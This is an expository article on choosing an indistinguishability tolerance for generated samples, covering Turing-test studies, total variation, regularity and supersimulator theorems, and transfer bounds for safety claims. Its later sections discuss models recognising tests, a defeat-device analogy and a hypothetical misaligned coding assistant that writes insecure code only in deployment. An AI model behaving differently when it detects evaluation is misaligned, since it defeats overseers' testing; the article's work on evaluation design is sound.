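# Tolerance thresholds for generated samples: how to choose epsilon and what it supports in a safety claim

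## What does it mean for generated samples to be indistinguishable within a tolerance?

People who assess AI systems for safety often use generated samples in place of real ones. A language model writes the messages of imaginary users, a simulator stands in for a factory or a market, and a trained model imitates a careful human whose time is expensive. The substitute is useful to the extent that it resembles what it replaces, which is usually measured by checking whether anything can tell the two apart. Nobody expects a perfect match, so the requirement includes a tolerance, written epsilon or ε, which limits how well a chosen set of tests may distinguish generated samples from real ones.

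### Turing's forecast

Before the notation existed, Turing (1950) described a version of the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

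That forecast already has the parts of a modern tolerance. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so Turing allowed 20 points above chance. He assumed average interrogators, not specialists in catching machines, and gave them five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures belong to his prediction, not to the test itself. The test was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man. That comparison of two error rates is closer to the present-day definition than the 70 per cent figure is.

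In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 284 students and online workers. Each interrogator texted one person and one machine at the same time, for up to five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73 per cent of its games, so they identified the real human in only 27 per cent, far below Turing's limit.

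If an interrogator reversed every verdict, her score would rise from 27 to 73 per cent, putting the same machine over the limit on the same conversations. The interrogators had detected a real difference between GPT-4.5 and people but had mistaken which was which. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could catch a weak machine. ELIZA passed for human in 23 per cent of its games, so interrogators identified it correctly in 77 per cent, which is 27 points above chance. Their score against GPT-4.5 was 23 points below chance.

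Jones and Bergen concede that doing significantly better than people might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine may simply be good at seeming human, as it may be good at writing poetry. That is a fair answer if the test is a contest in seeming human. It doesn't help someone who wants to use the machine's conversations in place of people's, because a source that seems more human than people do is still a different source. This is why the definition of advantage contains an absolute value.

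### The definitions

Call the real source of samples the reference distribution, P, and the model or simulator that produces the substitutes the generated distribution, Q. A sample can be one message, a whole conversation or a simulated year of weather; whoever sets up the comparison has to decide. A discriminator D is any procedure that looks at a sample and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on the two sources:

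$$\mathrm{adv}(D)=\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[D(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[D(x)=1]\Big|$$

We can apply the formula to an older experiment by Jones and Bergen, reported in *Who are you?*, in which interrogators talked to one partner at a time. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, and real people passed in 66 per cent. The interrogators' advantage was therefore 0.66 − 0.497, or about 0.16, even though GPT-4's pass rate was close to 50 per cent.

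The discriminator class, written 𝒟, is the set of discriminators that the generated samples have to fool. Q is indistinguishable from P within ε, for that class, if

$$\max_{D\in\mathcal{D}}\ \mathrm{adv}(D)\le\varepsilon$$

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses a condition of this form for prediction algorithms, drawing on cryptography and complexity theory. The condition is stricter than Turing's forecast because it uses the maximum advantage over the class, while Turing's forecast was about the average interrogator. If the average interrogator is right 70 per cent of the time, a few may still be right nearly every time, and if those few belong to the class, their advantage determines the maximum.

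Drop every limit on the class, including limits on computing power, and the largest advantage becomes the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Here A can be any set of outcomes, and it represents those on which a discriminator outputs 1. The two forms agree because P and Q each add up to 1, so whatever excess probability P has on some outcomes, Q must have on the others. The best discriminator outputs 1 exactly where P is larger, so its advantage is P's total excess, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives both forms and relies on the fact that no discriminator's advantage can exceed this distance.

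Total variation is convenient in proofs but usually impractical to measure. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) extend Turing's game to any two systems that exchange messages. They see no good way to test for closeness in total variation, since there can be infinitely many contexts in which to compare the two systems. In practice, then, someone has to choose a class of tests that the samples must pass.

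### From advantage to accuracy

Many experiments report accuracy instead of advantage. To convert, toss a fair coin, draw a sample from P on heads and from Q on tails, and ask D which it was, reading an output of 1 as "real". D is right when it outputs 1 on a real sample or 0 on a generated one:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\Pr_P[D=1]+\tfrac12\big(1-\Pr_Q[D=1]\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(\Pr_P[D=1]-\Pr_Q[D=1]\big)$$

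If the last bracket is negative, swapping the two outputs makes it positive. The best accuracy is therefore (1 + advantage)/2. A tolerance of 0.10 allows accuracy of up to 55 per cent, and a tolerance of 0.02 allows up to 51 per cent.

If any discriminator is allowed, the highest possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this limit from the error rate. For each possible text, the ideal detector picks the more likely source, so it is wrong whenever the text came from the less likely one. Its error rate is half the overlap between the two distributions, and no detector can do better. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use the formula to estimate the distance. They train a classifier on real and synthetic data and measure its error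 rate, R. The value 1 − 2R is a lower bound on the distance, because a better classifier might make fewer errors.

The even mix matters because accuracy depends on the proportion of generated texts. If one text in a hundred is generated, a discriminator that always answers "real" is right 99 per cent of the time but has an advantage of zero. Advantage does not depend on the mix, which is a good reason to state tolerances as advantages.

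How well a discriminator can do also depends on whether it gets one sample or two. Turing's interrogator compares a real conversation with a generated one, which is usually easier than judging one alone. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives ½ + TV − TV²/2 for the best detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random generated text as more machine-like than a random human one. The best accuracy on paired comparisons is at most this value. It is at least the single-sample figure, because a discriminator can always ignore one of the pair.

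| Total variation distance | Best accuracy, single samples | Best accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 51–52% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 55–59.5% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 62.5–71.9% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 70–82% |

Turing's figure of 70 per cent on pairs corresponds to a distance of between 0.23 and 0.40 on single conversations, provided the interrogator makes the best possible use of them. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts to automated judges. One of these, the commercial AI-text detector GPTZero, classified 77.4 per cent of individual dialogues correctly, compared with 89.4 per cent of pairs. Readers should therefore not treat a score from paired comparisons, such as a realism win rate (how often a judge picks the test transcript as the real one), as a single-sample accuracy.

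Conventions also differ between papers, and it is easy to miss a factor of two when turning a theorem into a test plan. Mitropolsky and colleagues define ε as accuracy minus one half, so their 0.05 is 0.10 in the terms used here. They also state one definition in L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) uses twice the error rate.

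The ε here bounds a difference between probabilities. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people, instead uses ε to bound a ratio of probabilities, so that adding or removing one person's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A limit on the ratio is called a multiplicative tolerance.

### A toy example

Suppose a model writes messages in place of a company's customers, and the messages vary only in whether they are short or long and whether they contain typos.

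| Message | P (real) | Q (generated) | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with typos | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Short, no typos | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Long, with typos | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Long, no typos | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.50, so the total variation distance is half that, 0.25. The best discriminator outputs 1 on short messages with typos and on long messages without typos. It outputs 1 for 70 per cent of real messages and 45 per cent of generated ones, so on an even mix of the two it is right 62.5 per cent of the time.

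A discriminator that uses only typos does much worse. Typos appear in 40 per cent of real messages and 35 per cent of generated ones, which gives an advantage of 0.05 and an accuracy of 52.5 per cent. A discriminator that uses only length has no advantage, since half the messages are short under both distributions. A tester whose class held just these two discriminators could truthfully report that the messages are indistinguishable within 0.05. The model matches the share of short messages and nearly matches the share with typos, but it misses the tendency of hurried customers to write messages that are both short and careless. Neither discriminator can detect this because each uses only one feature.

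Real judges miss things in the same way. On the transcripts that Hager and colleagues used, the original human interrogators were right 54.6 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9 per cent of the time and GPTZero 89.4 per cent. GPTZero's verdict still could not replace the others, because its accuracy fell to 59 per cent against ELIZA, where Claude was right every time. Hager and colleagues caution that their best judges are newer than the models in the transcripts and may have seen text from those models in training, so a new generator might be harder to detect.

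The human figure of 54.6 per cent is also misleading because it pools two differences from chance that run in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Interrogators were right 68.5 per cent of the time against machines without a persona and 39.9 per cent against machines with one. Changing a machine's prompt changes Q, so the absolute value of each difference has to be taken before averaging.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why a judge may fail: the distributions overlap, or the judge misses a real difference between them. They showed people and language models pairs of short answers to questions about stories, with one answer written by a human and the other by a machine. When the task was to pick the human answer over GPT-5's, people scored 0.27 on a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing. GPT-5 as the judge scored 2.01. A simple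 statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation sorted the answers with 92.5 per cent accuracy. People therefore scored low mostly because they missed differences that were there, and text that differs plainly from human writing would have met a tolerance based on their judgments.

### Three uses

Generated samples take the place of something real in three settings that matter for safety, and P and Q mean different things in each.

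Test conversations are meant to represent deployment. P is the distribution of conversations that a system has with its users after release, and Q is the distribution of conversations that testers write or have a model write. The discriminators of interest include the tested system itself, which might behave differently if it could tell a test from ordinary use. Schnell observes that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an examination and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write differently. Deployment has no single distribution either, so P for a coding assistant's users in March differs from P for a companion app's users in June.

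When a simulator stands in for the world, P is what actually happens and Q is what the simulator produces. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's predicted probabilities, and the program passes if the board cannot tell which it has. A program can pass this audit and still be wrong about every patient. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation on the files can separate the two groups. A program that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of survival then passes against every feasible discriminator.

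When an imitator stands in for a trusted demonstrator, P is the behaviour of a person or an existing policy that people have reason to trust, and Q is the behaviour of a model trained to copy it. Mitropolsky and colleagues define a game of this type, in which one agent imitates another and a second copy of the imitated agent acts as the judge. That choice of judge suits their purpose, which was to compare nine language models. A developer who wants an imitator to inherit a demonstrator's good conduct could pick other judges, including some that look only for particular kinds of misconduct and ignore style.

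## How does the strength of the discriminator class change what a given epsilon means?

Suppose a generator only picks at random from a list of real customer conversations. A discriminator with a copy of the list can output 1 on everything that isn't on it. New customers almost never repeat an old conversation word for word, so its advantage is practically 1. Discriminators that check length, spelling or tone have an advantage below 0.01 if the list is long enough, because those features occur in much the same proportions on the list as among customers at large. P and Q are the same in both comparisons, so an epsilon quoted without its discriminator class could describe a near-perfect match or no match at all.

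### How long the list has to be

Let the class contain N discriminators and the list contain m independent real samples. For a single discriminator, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true value) puts the chance of an advantage above ε at no more than 2e^(−2mε²). For the whole class the chance is at most N times that. Once the total falls below 1, at least one list must fool every discriminator, which happens when

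$$m>\frac{\ln(2N)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A list of about 72,500 conversations is enough to fool a fixed set of a million discriminators to within 0.01. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of discriminators, so the argument extends to neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit parameters can take at most 2^16,000,000 forms, for which the formula gives a list of about 55 billion conversations. Although that list would take a lot of storage, it would contain very little variety, since 36 independent yes-or-no choices in a conversation already produce more variants.

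Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a version of this for networks with continuous parameters. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a discriminator until the discriminator can do no better than guess. Their theorem covers every discriminator with p parameters, and a list of real samples fools all of them, with overwhelming probability, once

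$$m\ \ge\ \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here L limits how fast a discriminator's output can change as its parameters change. Δ and L_φ describe the scoring function, and both equal 1 when the score is the advantage. The theorem gives no value for the constant c, so the count of 16-bit networks is more useful for a worked number. Both formulas grow roughly in proportion to p/ε², so halving epsilon requires a list about four times as long.

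Showing the discriminator more real samples does not help it detect the gap, because its capacity is the limit. Arora and colleagues also measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which corresponds to a discriminator of unlimited capacity. Between a high-dimensional Gaussian and any finite list of samples from it, this divergence takes its largest possible value. They add that if the human visual cortex works like a network of moderate capacity, pictures from a generator that only reproduces such a list could look realistic to people even though the generator had never learned the distribution.

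Discriminators that see many samples at once can do better. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) proposed a test based on the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If batches of s generated samples often contain a duplicate, the generator probably has only about s² different outputs. For the list of 55 billion, a batch of roughly 277,000 would have an even chance of containing a repeat, while real conversations of any length would hardly ever repeat. The estimate can mislead when a generator produces one output a tenth of the time and is otherwise varied, although that repetition would be a fault too. A stated tolerance should therefore include how many samples each discriminator receives.

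Even so, discriminators can miss some properties. Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023), in *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, discuss random permutations, which never map two inputs to the same output. An ordinary random function on n-bit strings does have such collisions, but a tester who makes far fewer than 2^(n/2) queries is unlikely to find one. Cryptographic applications can depend on there being none. Hu and colleagues therefore impose such global conditions separately, under the name "truthfulness", rather than expecting a limited class of discriminators to enforce them.

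### Fidelity scores

Developers of image generators often report a fidelity score instead of an advantage. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which passes real and generated images through an already trained network and compares the mean and covariance of the resulting features. Two sources that match on both get a perfect FID, however much they differ otherwise. Two other scores, precision and recall, are reported as a pair. Precision measures how many generated samples fall in the region that real samples occupy, and recall measures how much of that region the generated samples cover. Each of these scores acts like a small discriminator class fixed in advance without any particular use in mind. The list of stored conversations would do well on all of them if it were long.

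Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested twelve precision and recall-type scores, not including FID, on simple artificial cases with known answers. In one case, the real and generated data differed greatly in a single dimension and agreed in many others. A discriminator that looked only at that dimension would have had an advantage near 1, yet all twelve scores failed the check. Most of them use Euclidean distance, which combines differences across all dimensions, so a large difference in one dimension is hard to detect when many others match. The two scores that came closest to passing use a feature network trained on the real data.

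The scores also lack a fixed scale. On some of the checks with 64 dimensions, the best attainable integrated α-precision score was about 0.5, while with fewer dimensions 0.5 meant poor data. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve scores can show whether a generator is good, as opposed to better than another. They accept that an imperfect score can still be useful if its users know where it fails. That is a reasonable defence of using the scores to choose between two generators, but a tolerance is a claim about one generator, and the scores are unsuitable for supporting such a claim.

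### The regularity lemma

Replaying a list is a crude way to pass. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that a compact program can also fool every discriminator up to a given size, however complicated the real source is. The simplest setting resembles the medical board's audit: x is a patient's file, g(x) is the true probability of survival, and a simulator draws outcomes from its own function h(x) instead. Size is the number of logic gates in a circuit. In the form that Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, give, the lemma guarantees for every g, every s and every ε a simulator of size O(s/ε²) that no discriminator of size s can detect with an advantage above ε. (The O hides a constant factor.)

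The bound comes from boosting, a method that builds a good predictor out of many small corrections. Start with h(x) = ½ for every input and suppose that some discriminator A has an advantage α greater than ε. Define f(x) = A(x,1) − A(x,0), which is 1, 0 or −1 and records how A's output depends on the outcome. A's advantage is then the absolute value of the average of f(x)(g(x) − h(x)). If that average is negative, reverse the sign of f. Now correct the simulator by adding αf(x) to h(x), and cut off the result at 0 and 1. Before the cut-off, the mean squared error satisfies

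$$\mathbb{E}[(g-h-\alpha f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2]-2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)]+\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2]-\alpha^2$$

The cut-off cannot increase the error, because g lies between 0 and 1. The error starts at no more than ¼ and every correction removes more than ε², so the process stops within 1/(4ε²) corrections. Each correction adds a circuit about as large as the discriminator that prompted it, so the total size is O(s/ε²).

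In a small example, the tolerance is 0.05 and half the patients smoke. Smokers survive with probability 0.3 and non-smokers with probability 0.7, but the simulator gives everyone a survival probability of 0.5. A discriminator that outputs 1 on surviving non-smokers does so for 35 per cent of real records and 25 per cent of simulated ones. Its advantage is the difference, 0.10, which exceeds the tolerance, so the simulator's survival probability for non-smokers is raised to 0.6. The same check on surviving smokers lowers their probability to 0.4. Both discriminators now have an advantage of exactly 0.05, so the simulator passes, although its survival probability is still off by 0.1 for every patient.

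The result changes if we add to the class a discriminator that outputs 1 for non-smokers who survive and smokers who die. It outputs 1 for 70 per cent of real records and 60 per cent of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.10. Correcting for this difference brings both figures to their true values.

By this argument, a tolerance of 0.10 needs at most 25 corrections, a tolerance of 0.05 at most 100, and a tolerance of 0.01 at most 2,500. Halving epsilon quadruples the limit, though a particular case may need far fewer corrections, as the example did. Dwork and Tankala recount a later result that any simulator using the discriminators only as black boxes must, in the worst case, query them on the order of 1/ε² times. This makes quadratic growth hard to avoid for such simulators.

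The guarantee can fail against a discriminator only moderately larger than the simulator. For any size s, Trevisan and colleagues find a function g that no circuit of size s can approximate but that a somewhat larger circuit can compute exactly. The larger circuit can check whether an outcome equals g(x). Real outcomes always do, while outcomes from any simulator of size s match at most 55 per cent of the time, so the discriminator's advantage is at least 0.45. An epsilon of 0.01 against one size of discriminator therefore shows very little about somewhat larger discriminators.

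The lemma can also rule out the short list. Suppose that no string of n bits has a probability above 2^−(n−k) under P. Trevisan and colleagues then obtain a simulator with the same limit, so it cannot concentrate on a few outputs. Its size is s multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε and 2^k. For data close to random noise, k is small and the bound is useful. But nearly all strings of letters are gibberish, so for a page of text k is in the thousands and the bound is too large to be useful.

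A yes-or-no outcome is also much simpler than a message. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) treats outcomes of ℓ bits, and the computation required is polynomial in 2^ℓ. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so 2^ℓ is the size of the vocabulary. Ten tokens take 170 bits, so 2^ℓ is about 10^51. A useful theorem about text therefore has to treat it as a sequence of tokens rather than as one large outcome.

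### Simulators that fool larger discriminators

The example in which a larger circuit exposes the simulator works because we fix the simulator's size first and then choose a function g that is too hard for it. Dwork and Tankala reverse that order. In the regularity lemma, we can choose any size s, and for every g there is a simulator that fools discriminators of size s. In their version, we choose g first, and then there is some size s, within a range that doesn't depend on g, and a simulator of size at most s that fools discriminators as large as s^k. They call this simulator a supersimulator.

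Repeated correction can produce a simulator that withstands discriminators much larger than itself. We start with a small simulator and test it against much larger discriminators. If one of them has an advantage above ε, we use it to correct the simulator, which makes the simulator much larger but reduces its squared error by more than ε². We then test the new version against discriminators much larger than it. The error can fall by that much only about 1/ε² times, so at some step no discriminator has an advantage above ε. Which step that is depends on g, so it can't be known beforehand.

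The price is the height of the ladder. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026), which supersedes the earlier paper, s lies between n and

$$n^{\,k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$$

where n is the number of input bits. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give n^(10^300) as the upper end of the range. Even with n = 2 that number has about 3 × 10^299 digits. Halving epsilon quadruples the exponent on k. They use supersimulators as a tool in proofs, to work out which properties of an unknown function an efficient tester can check from a few examples, and the bound suits that purpose. It gives no help to an auditor with a fixed budget, who has to know in advance which discriminators the simulator will withstand.

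### What the discriminator may see

A discriminator's strength depends on its access as well as its size. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to the program that their medical board audits. With no access, the board sees only files and outcomes. With sample access, it also sees the probability that the program gave to each patient. Oracle access lets the board query the program about any patient, and code access also gives it the full program. More access makes the same epsilon harder to satisfy and may require a larger program.

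| Access | Size of program that suffices |
|---|---|
| None | O(s/ε²) |
| Samples | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle, with q queries | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

In the table, s is the size of the discriminators and d is the number of bits in a patient's file. The code-access bound applies to discriminators whose size is a fixed power of the combined length of the file and the program.

After two corrections, the simulator gave non-smokers a probability of 0.6 and smokers 0.4. With sample access, a board sees these probabilities and can check how often the outcome the simulator rated more likely occurred. It occurred in 70 per cent of real records and 60 per cent of simulated ones, so the board finds an advantage of 0.10 without having to know that smoking matters.

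The program can grow much more when discriminators have oracle access, because they can run it. When a discriminator succeeds, the corrected program has to contain a copy of the old one for every query the discriminator made. With two queries, the size roughly doubles at each correction. Under the limits derived above, a tolerance of 0.10 allows 25 doublings, or a factor of about 34 million, and a tolerance of 0.05 allows 100 doublings, or a factor of about 10^30.

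Dwork and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting cliques (groups of points in a network that all connect to one another) is as hard as computer scientists believe. In their construction, a discriminator queries the program on easy questions and uses the answers to check the program's performance on harder ones, which the discriminator could never have answered alone. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should at least be able to query it. Similar caution is sensible for test conversations, because a judge who can only read finished transcripts belongs to a weaker class than one who can also prompt the generator.

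### Next-token prediction

None of these results shows that ordinary training yields a generator that passes, but *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala) proves something close to that. Developers train language models to predict the next token by minimising a loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the actual next token. The theorem concerns what minimising this loss implies for longer stretches of text.

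Their discriminator judges a document up to some position i, together with the k tokens that follow. The earlier text always comes from a real document, and the k tokens come either from that document or from the model. The advantage is an average over all n positions:

$$\mathrm{adv}(D)=\left|\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[D_i(x)\mid \text{same text before } i\big]-D_i(y)\Big)\right|$$

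P is the distribution of the training documents and Q is the model. Both are recurrent neural networks here, model and discriminator alike, meaning networks that read a text token by token and carry a memory forward. If d is the largest size allowed to a discriminator (the paper also writes ℓ for it), then a model of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{k^2(d+k)}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

is enough for every such discriminator to have an advantage of at most ε. The length of the documents does not appear in the bound. Halving epsilon multiplies it by 16.

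The proof again uses boosting. Suppose a discriminator outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text, with advantage α. Multiplying the probability of every continuation it flags by e^(−α) and then rescaling makes the model produce fewer of them. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token. A slightly larger network can make this correction internally.

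This argument doesn't require finding a discriminator. It compares the best trained model of one size with the best of the next size up. If the loss falls by less than ε²/4k, no discriminator in the class has an advantage above ε against the smaller model, because a correction based on it would have lowered the loss by more. The loss can fall by at least that threshold only a limited number of times, so the test fails at only a limited number of sizes. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a range ten times as large as that number, so the first attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.9. For windows of 100 tokens and an epsilon of 0.1, the threshold is a fall of 0.000025 in the loss per token.

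The exponent is 4 because the network's total size grows with the square of the number of corrections, and about k/ε² corrections may be needed. Each correction enlarges the network's memory by a fixed amount and adds a part as large as the memory has become.

A model's loss also bounds the discriminator's advantage more directly. If the loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by δ per token, no discriminator with a window of k tokens can have an advantage above √(kδ/2), whatever its size. This bound is of limited use because an excess of 0.01 per token with a window of 100 tokens gives a limit of 0.71, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss for human text. The theorem needs only the comparison between two sizes, but it covers only discriminators of bounded size.

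Several of its conditions matter to anyone who would rely on it for generated test conversations:

- **The window.** A discriminator judges k new tokens at a time. A model that contradicts itself only over a longer stretch of its own writing can still pass.
- **Real prefixes.** The text before the window always comes from the training distribution. In a long simulated conversation the model mostly continues text that it wrote itself, and the theorem does not cover that situation.
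- **Averaging over positions.** In a document of 1,000 tokens, a discriminator could have an advantage of 1 at ten positions and none elsewhere, and the average would be 0.01.
- **The reference distribution.** The model matches its training documents, which may differ from the conversations that a system has after release.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network of each size. Gradient descent, the method developers use, is not guaranteed to do this, and most large models today are transformers, not recurrent networks. Cao and Vempala leave open how many training documents the result requires. Their model may also be slow, because its running time grows exponentially with the window. They suspect this is unavoidable for some texts. For example, if each document is a large number followed by its prime factors, a small discriminator can check the factors by multiplying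 them, but no known method finds them quickly.

Even so, the result is a reason to expect ordinary training to produce good local imitation. If a small network can check a short algebraic derivation, a model that is large and well trained enough must produce derivations that pass that check about as often as those in its training data. Longer and subtler checks require larger models.

### Infinitely many tests

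All these bounds assume a fixed source of real data. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops that assumption. In each round, its algorithm outputs a probability distribution over the next outcome, then observes the real outcome, which an adversary may choose. It picks each distribution so that a chosen class of tests will find little difference between the generated and real outcomes over time, without trying to discover the true source. The average gap between real and generated outcomes on these tests over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

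A discriminator class can be infinite and still miss some errors. In Farina and Perdomo's example for language, the tests are all linear functions of a fixed numerical summary of the preceding text, such as the internal representation from an already trained model. The gap is at most 4‖h‖√(G/T), where ‖h‖ measures the size of the test's weights, G is the largest squared length of a summary, and T is the number of tokens. With ‖h‖ and G both equal to 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes 160,000 tokens, and 0.005 takes 640,000. Farina and Perdomo do not claim that the generated distribution comes close to a true one. If two pieces of text have the same summary, every test in the class treats them alike, so an error that depends on the difference between them can persist however long the algorithm runs.

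## Which safety claims follow from a small epsilon, and which do not?

Suppose a company's staff answer medical questions from customers, and one answer in a thousand contains dangerous advice. The company wants to replace the staff with a model that imitates them, and has shown that the model's answers are indistinguishable from the staff's within an epsilon of 0.01. The model then gives dangerous advice in at most 11 answers per thousand, provided that the discriminator class includes a check for dangerous advice.

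Call that check H. It is a harm test, a discriminator that outputs 1 when a sample is, or leads to, the harm in question. Because H belongs to the class, its advantage cannot exceed the largest in the class:

$$\big|\Pr_Q[H=1]-\Pr_P[H=1]\big|\ \le\ \max_{D\in\mathcal D}\mathrm{adv}(D)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

and therefore

$$\Pr_Q[H=1]\ \le\ \Pr_P[H=1]+\varepsilon$$

We can call this result the transfer inequality, and it extends to harms that come in degrees. If a score between 0 and 1 measures severity, its mean is the probability that severity exceeds t, averaged over t from 0 to 1. When all the tests "severity exceeds t" belong to the class, mean severity also differs by at most ε between the two distributions.

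Someone who already has a working harm test can run it on the model's answers without using the inequality. The inequality is useful when a guarantee covers a whole class of harm tests, including ones nobody has written yet, or when the distribution of interest lies in the future, as it usually does in testing. The inequality also holds with P and Q exchanged, so a harm rate measured on test conversations bounds the rate in deployment.

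### The tested model as a discriminator

Let P be the inputs a model receives after release and Q the inputs testers give it. A procedure that runs the model on an input, grades the output, and returns 1 if the model misbehaved is a discriminator. Its advantage is the gap between the model's misbehaviour rates in deployment and in tests. If the discriminator class contains every function the model can compute, followed by the grader, and no member has an advantage above ε, then the two rates differ by at most ε. This is also true if the model uses random numbers, because the bound holds for every fixed choice of them and therefore for the average.

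The grader matters most for accidental failures. If part of a model's computation selects the inputs on which to write insecure code, the model already has enough computing power to make that selection. A model that writes insecure code by mistake has made no such selection, and finding the flaw may take more computation than writing the code did.

The argument holds whatever the model's motives, and even if it has none. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, recall the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. That software was a discriminator with a large advantage. If the test had looked like ordinary driving to the car's sensors, the software could not have lowered emissions in the test without also lowering them on the road. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*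 (2026), which takes its title from the legal name for such software, concludes that evaluators should now assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test.

A safety case can fail even when the tolerance is small. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, a company gives even odds that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would deliberately write insecure code. The company runs 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a random 1 per cent of all inputs, a clean test record would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this safety case naive because it assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code at the same rate in tests and in deployment. Under a tolerance of 0.01, the assistant could write no insecure code in tests and still write it on 1 per cent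 of deployment inputs. A clean record would then leave the odds even, and a misaligned assistant would write about 100 insecure programs in deployment.

Current models can tell many tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. If the AUROC is a, at least one cut-off has an advantage of 1 − √(2(1−a)) or more, which is 0.31 for the weakest models and 0.53 for the strongest. So no tolerance below 0.53 could hold for the strongest model on these transcripts. With a tolerance that large, the inequality would allow a model that never misbehaved in testing to misbehave in half of its deployment. This doesn't mean that any of the models would, because Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they tend to act on it. Their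 tests were also mostly standard benchmarks, which weren't designed to resemble real traffic.

### Classifiers used in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a related bound for classifiers trained on one source of data and used on another. Their example is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail (Q) and then given to a new user (P). Let 𝓗 be the set of possible filters. The discriminators are the disagreements between pairs of filters, so each one outputs 1 when its two filters classify a message differently. If none has an advantage above ε, then every filter h in the set satisfies

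$$\mathrm{err}_P(h)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_Q(h)+\varepsilon+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal H}\big(\mathrm{err}_P(g)+\mathrm{err}_Q(g)\big)$$

where err is the error rate. The extra term λ is there because the harm test in this case is "the filter is wrong", and the class may not contain it. Perhaps no filter in the set agrees with what users actually consider spam. The proof replaces the users' verdict with g, the filter with the lowest combined error:

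$$\mathrm{err}_P(h)\le \Pr_P[h\ne g]+\mathrm{err}_P(g)\le \Pr_Q[h\ne g]+\varepsilon+\mathrm{err}_P(g)\le \mathrm{err}_Q(h)+\mathrm{err}_Q(g)+\varepsilon+\mathrm{err}_P(g)$$

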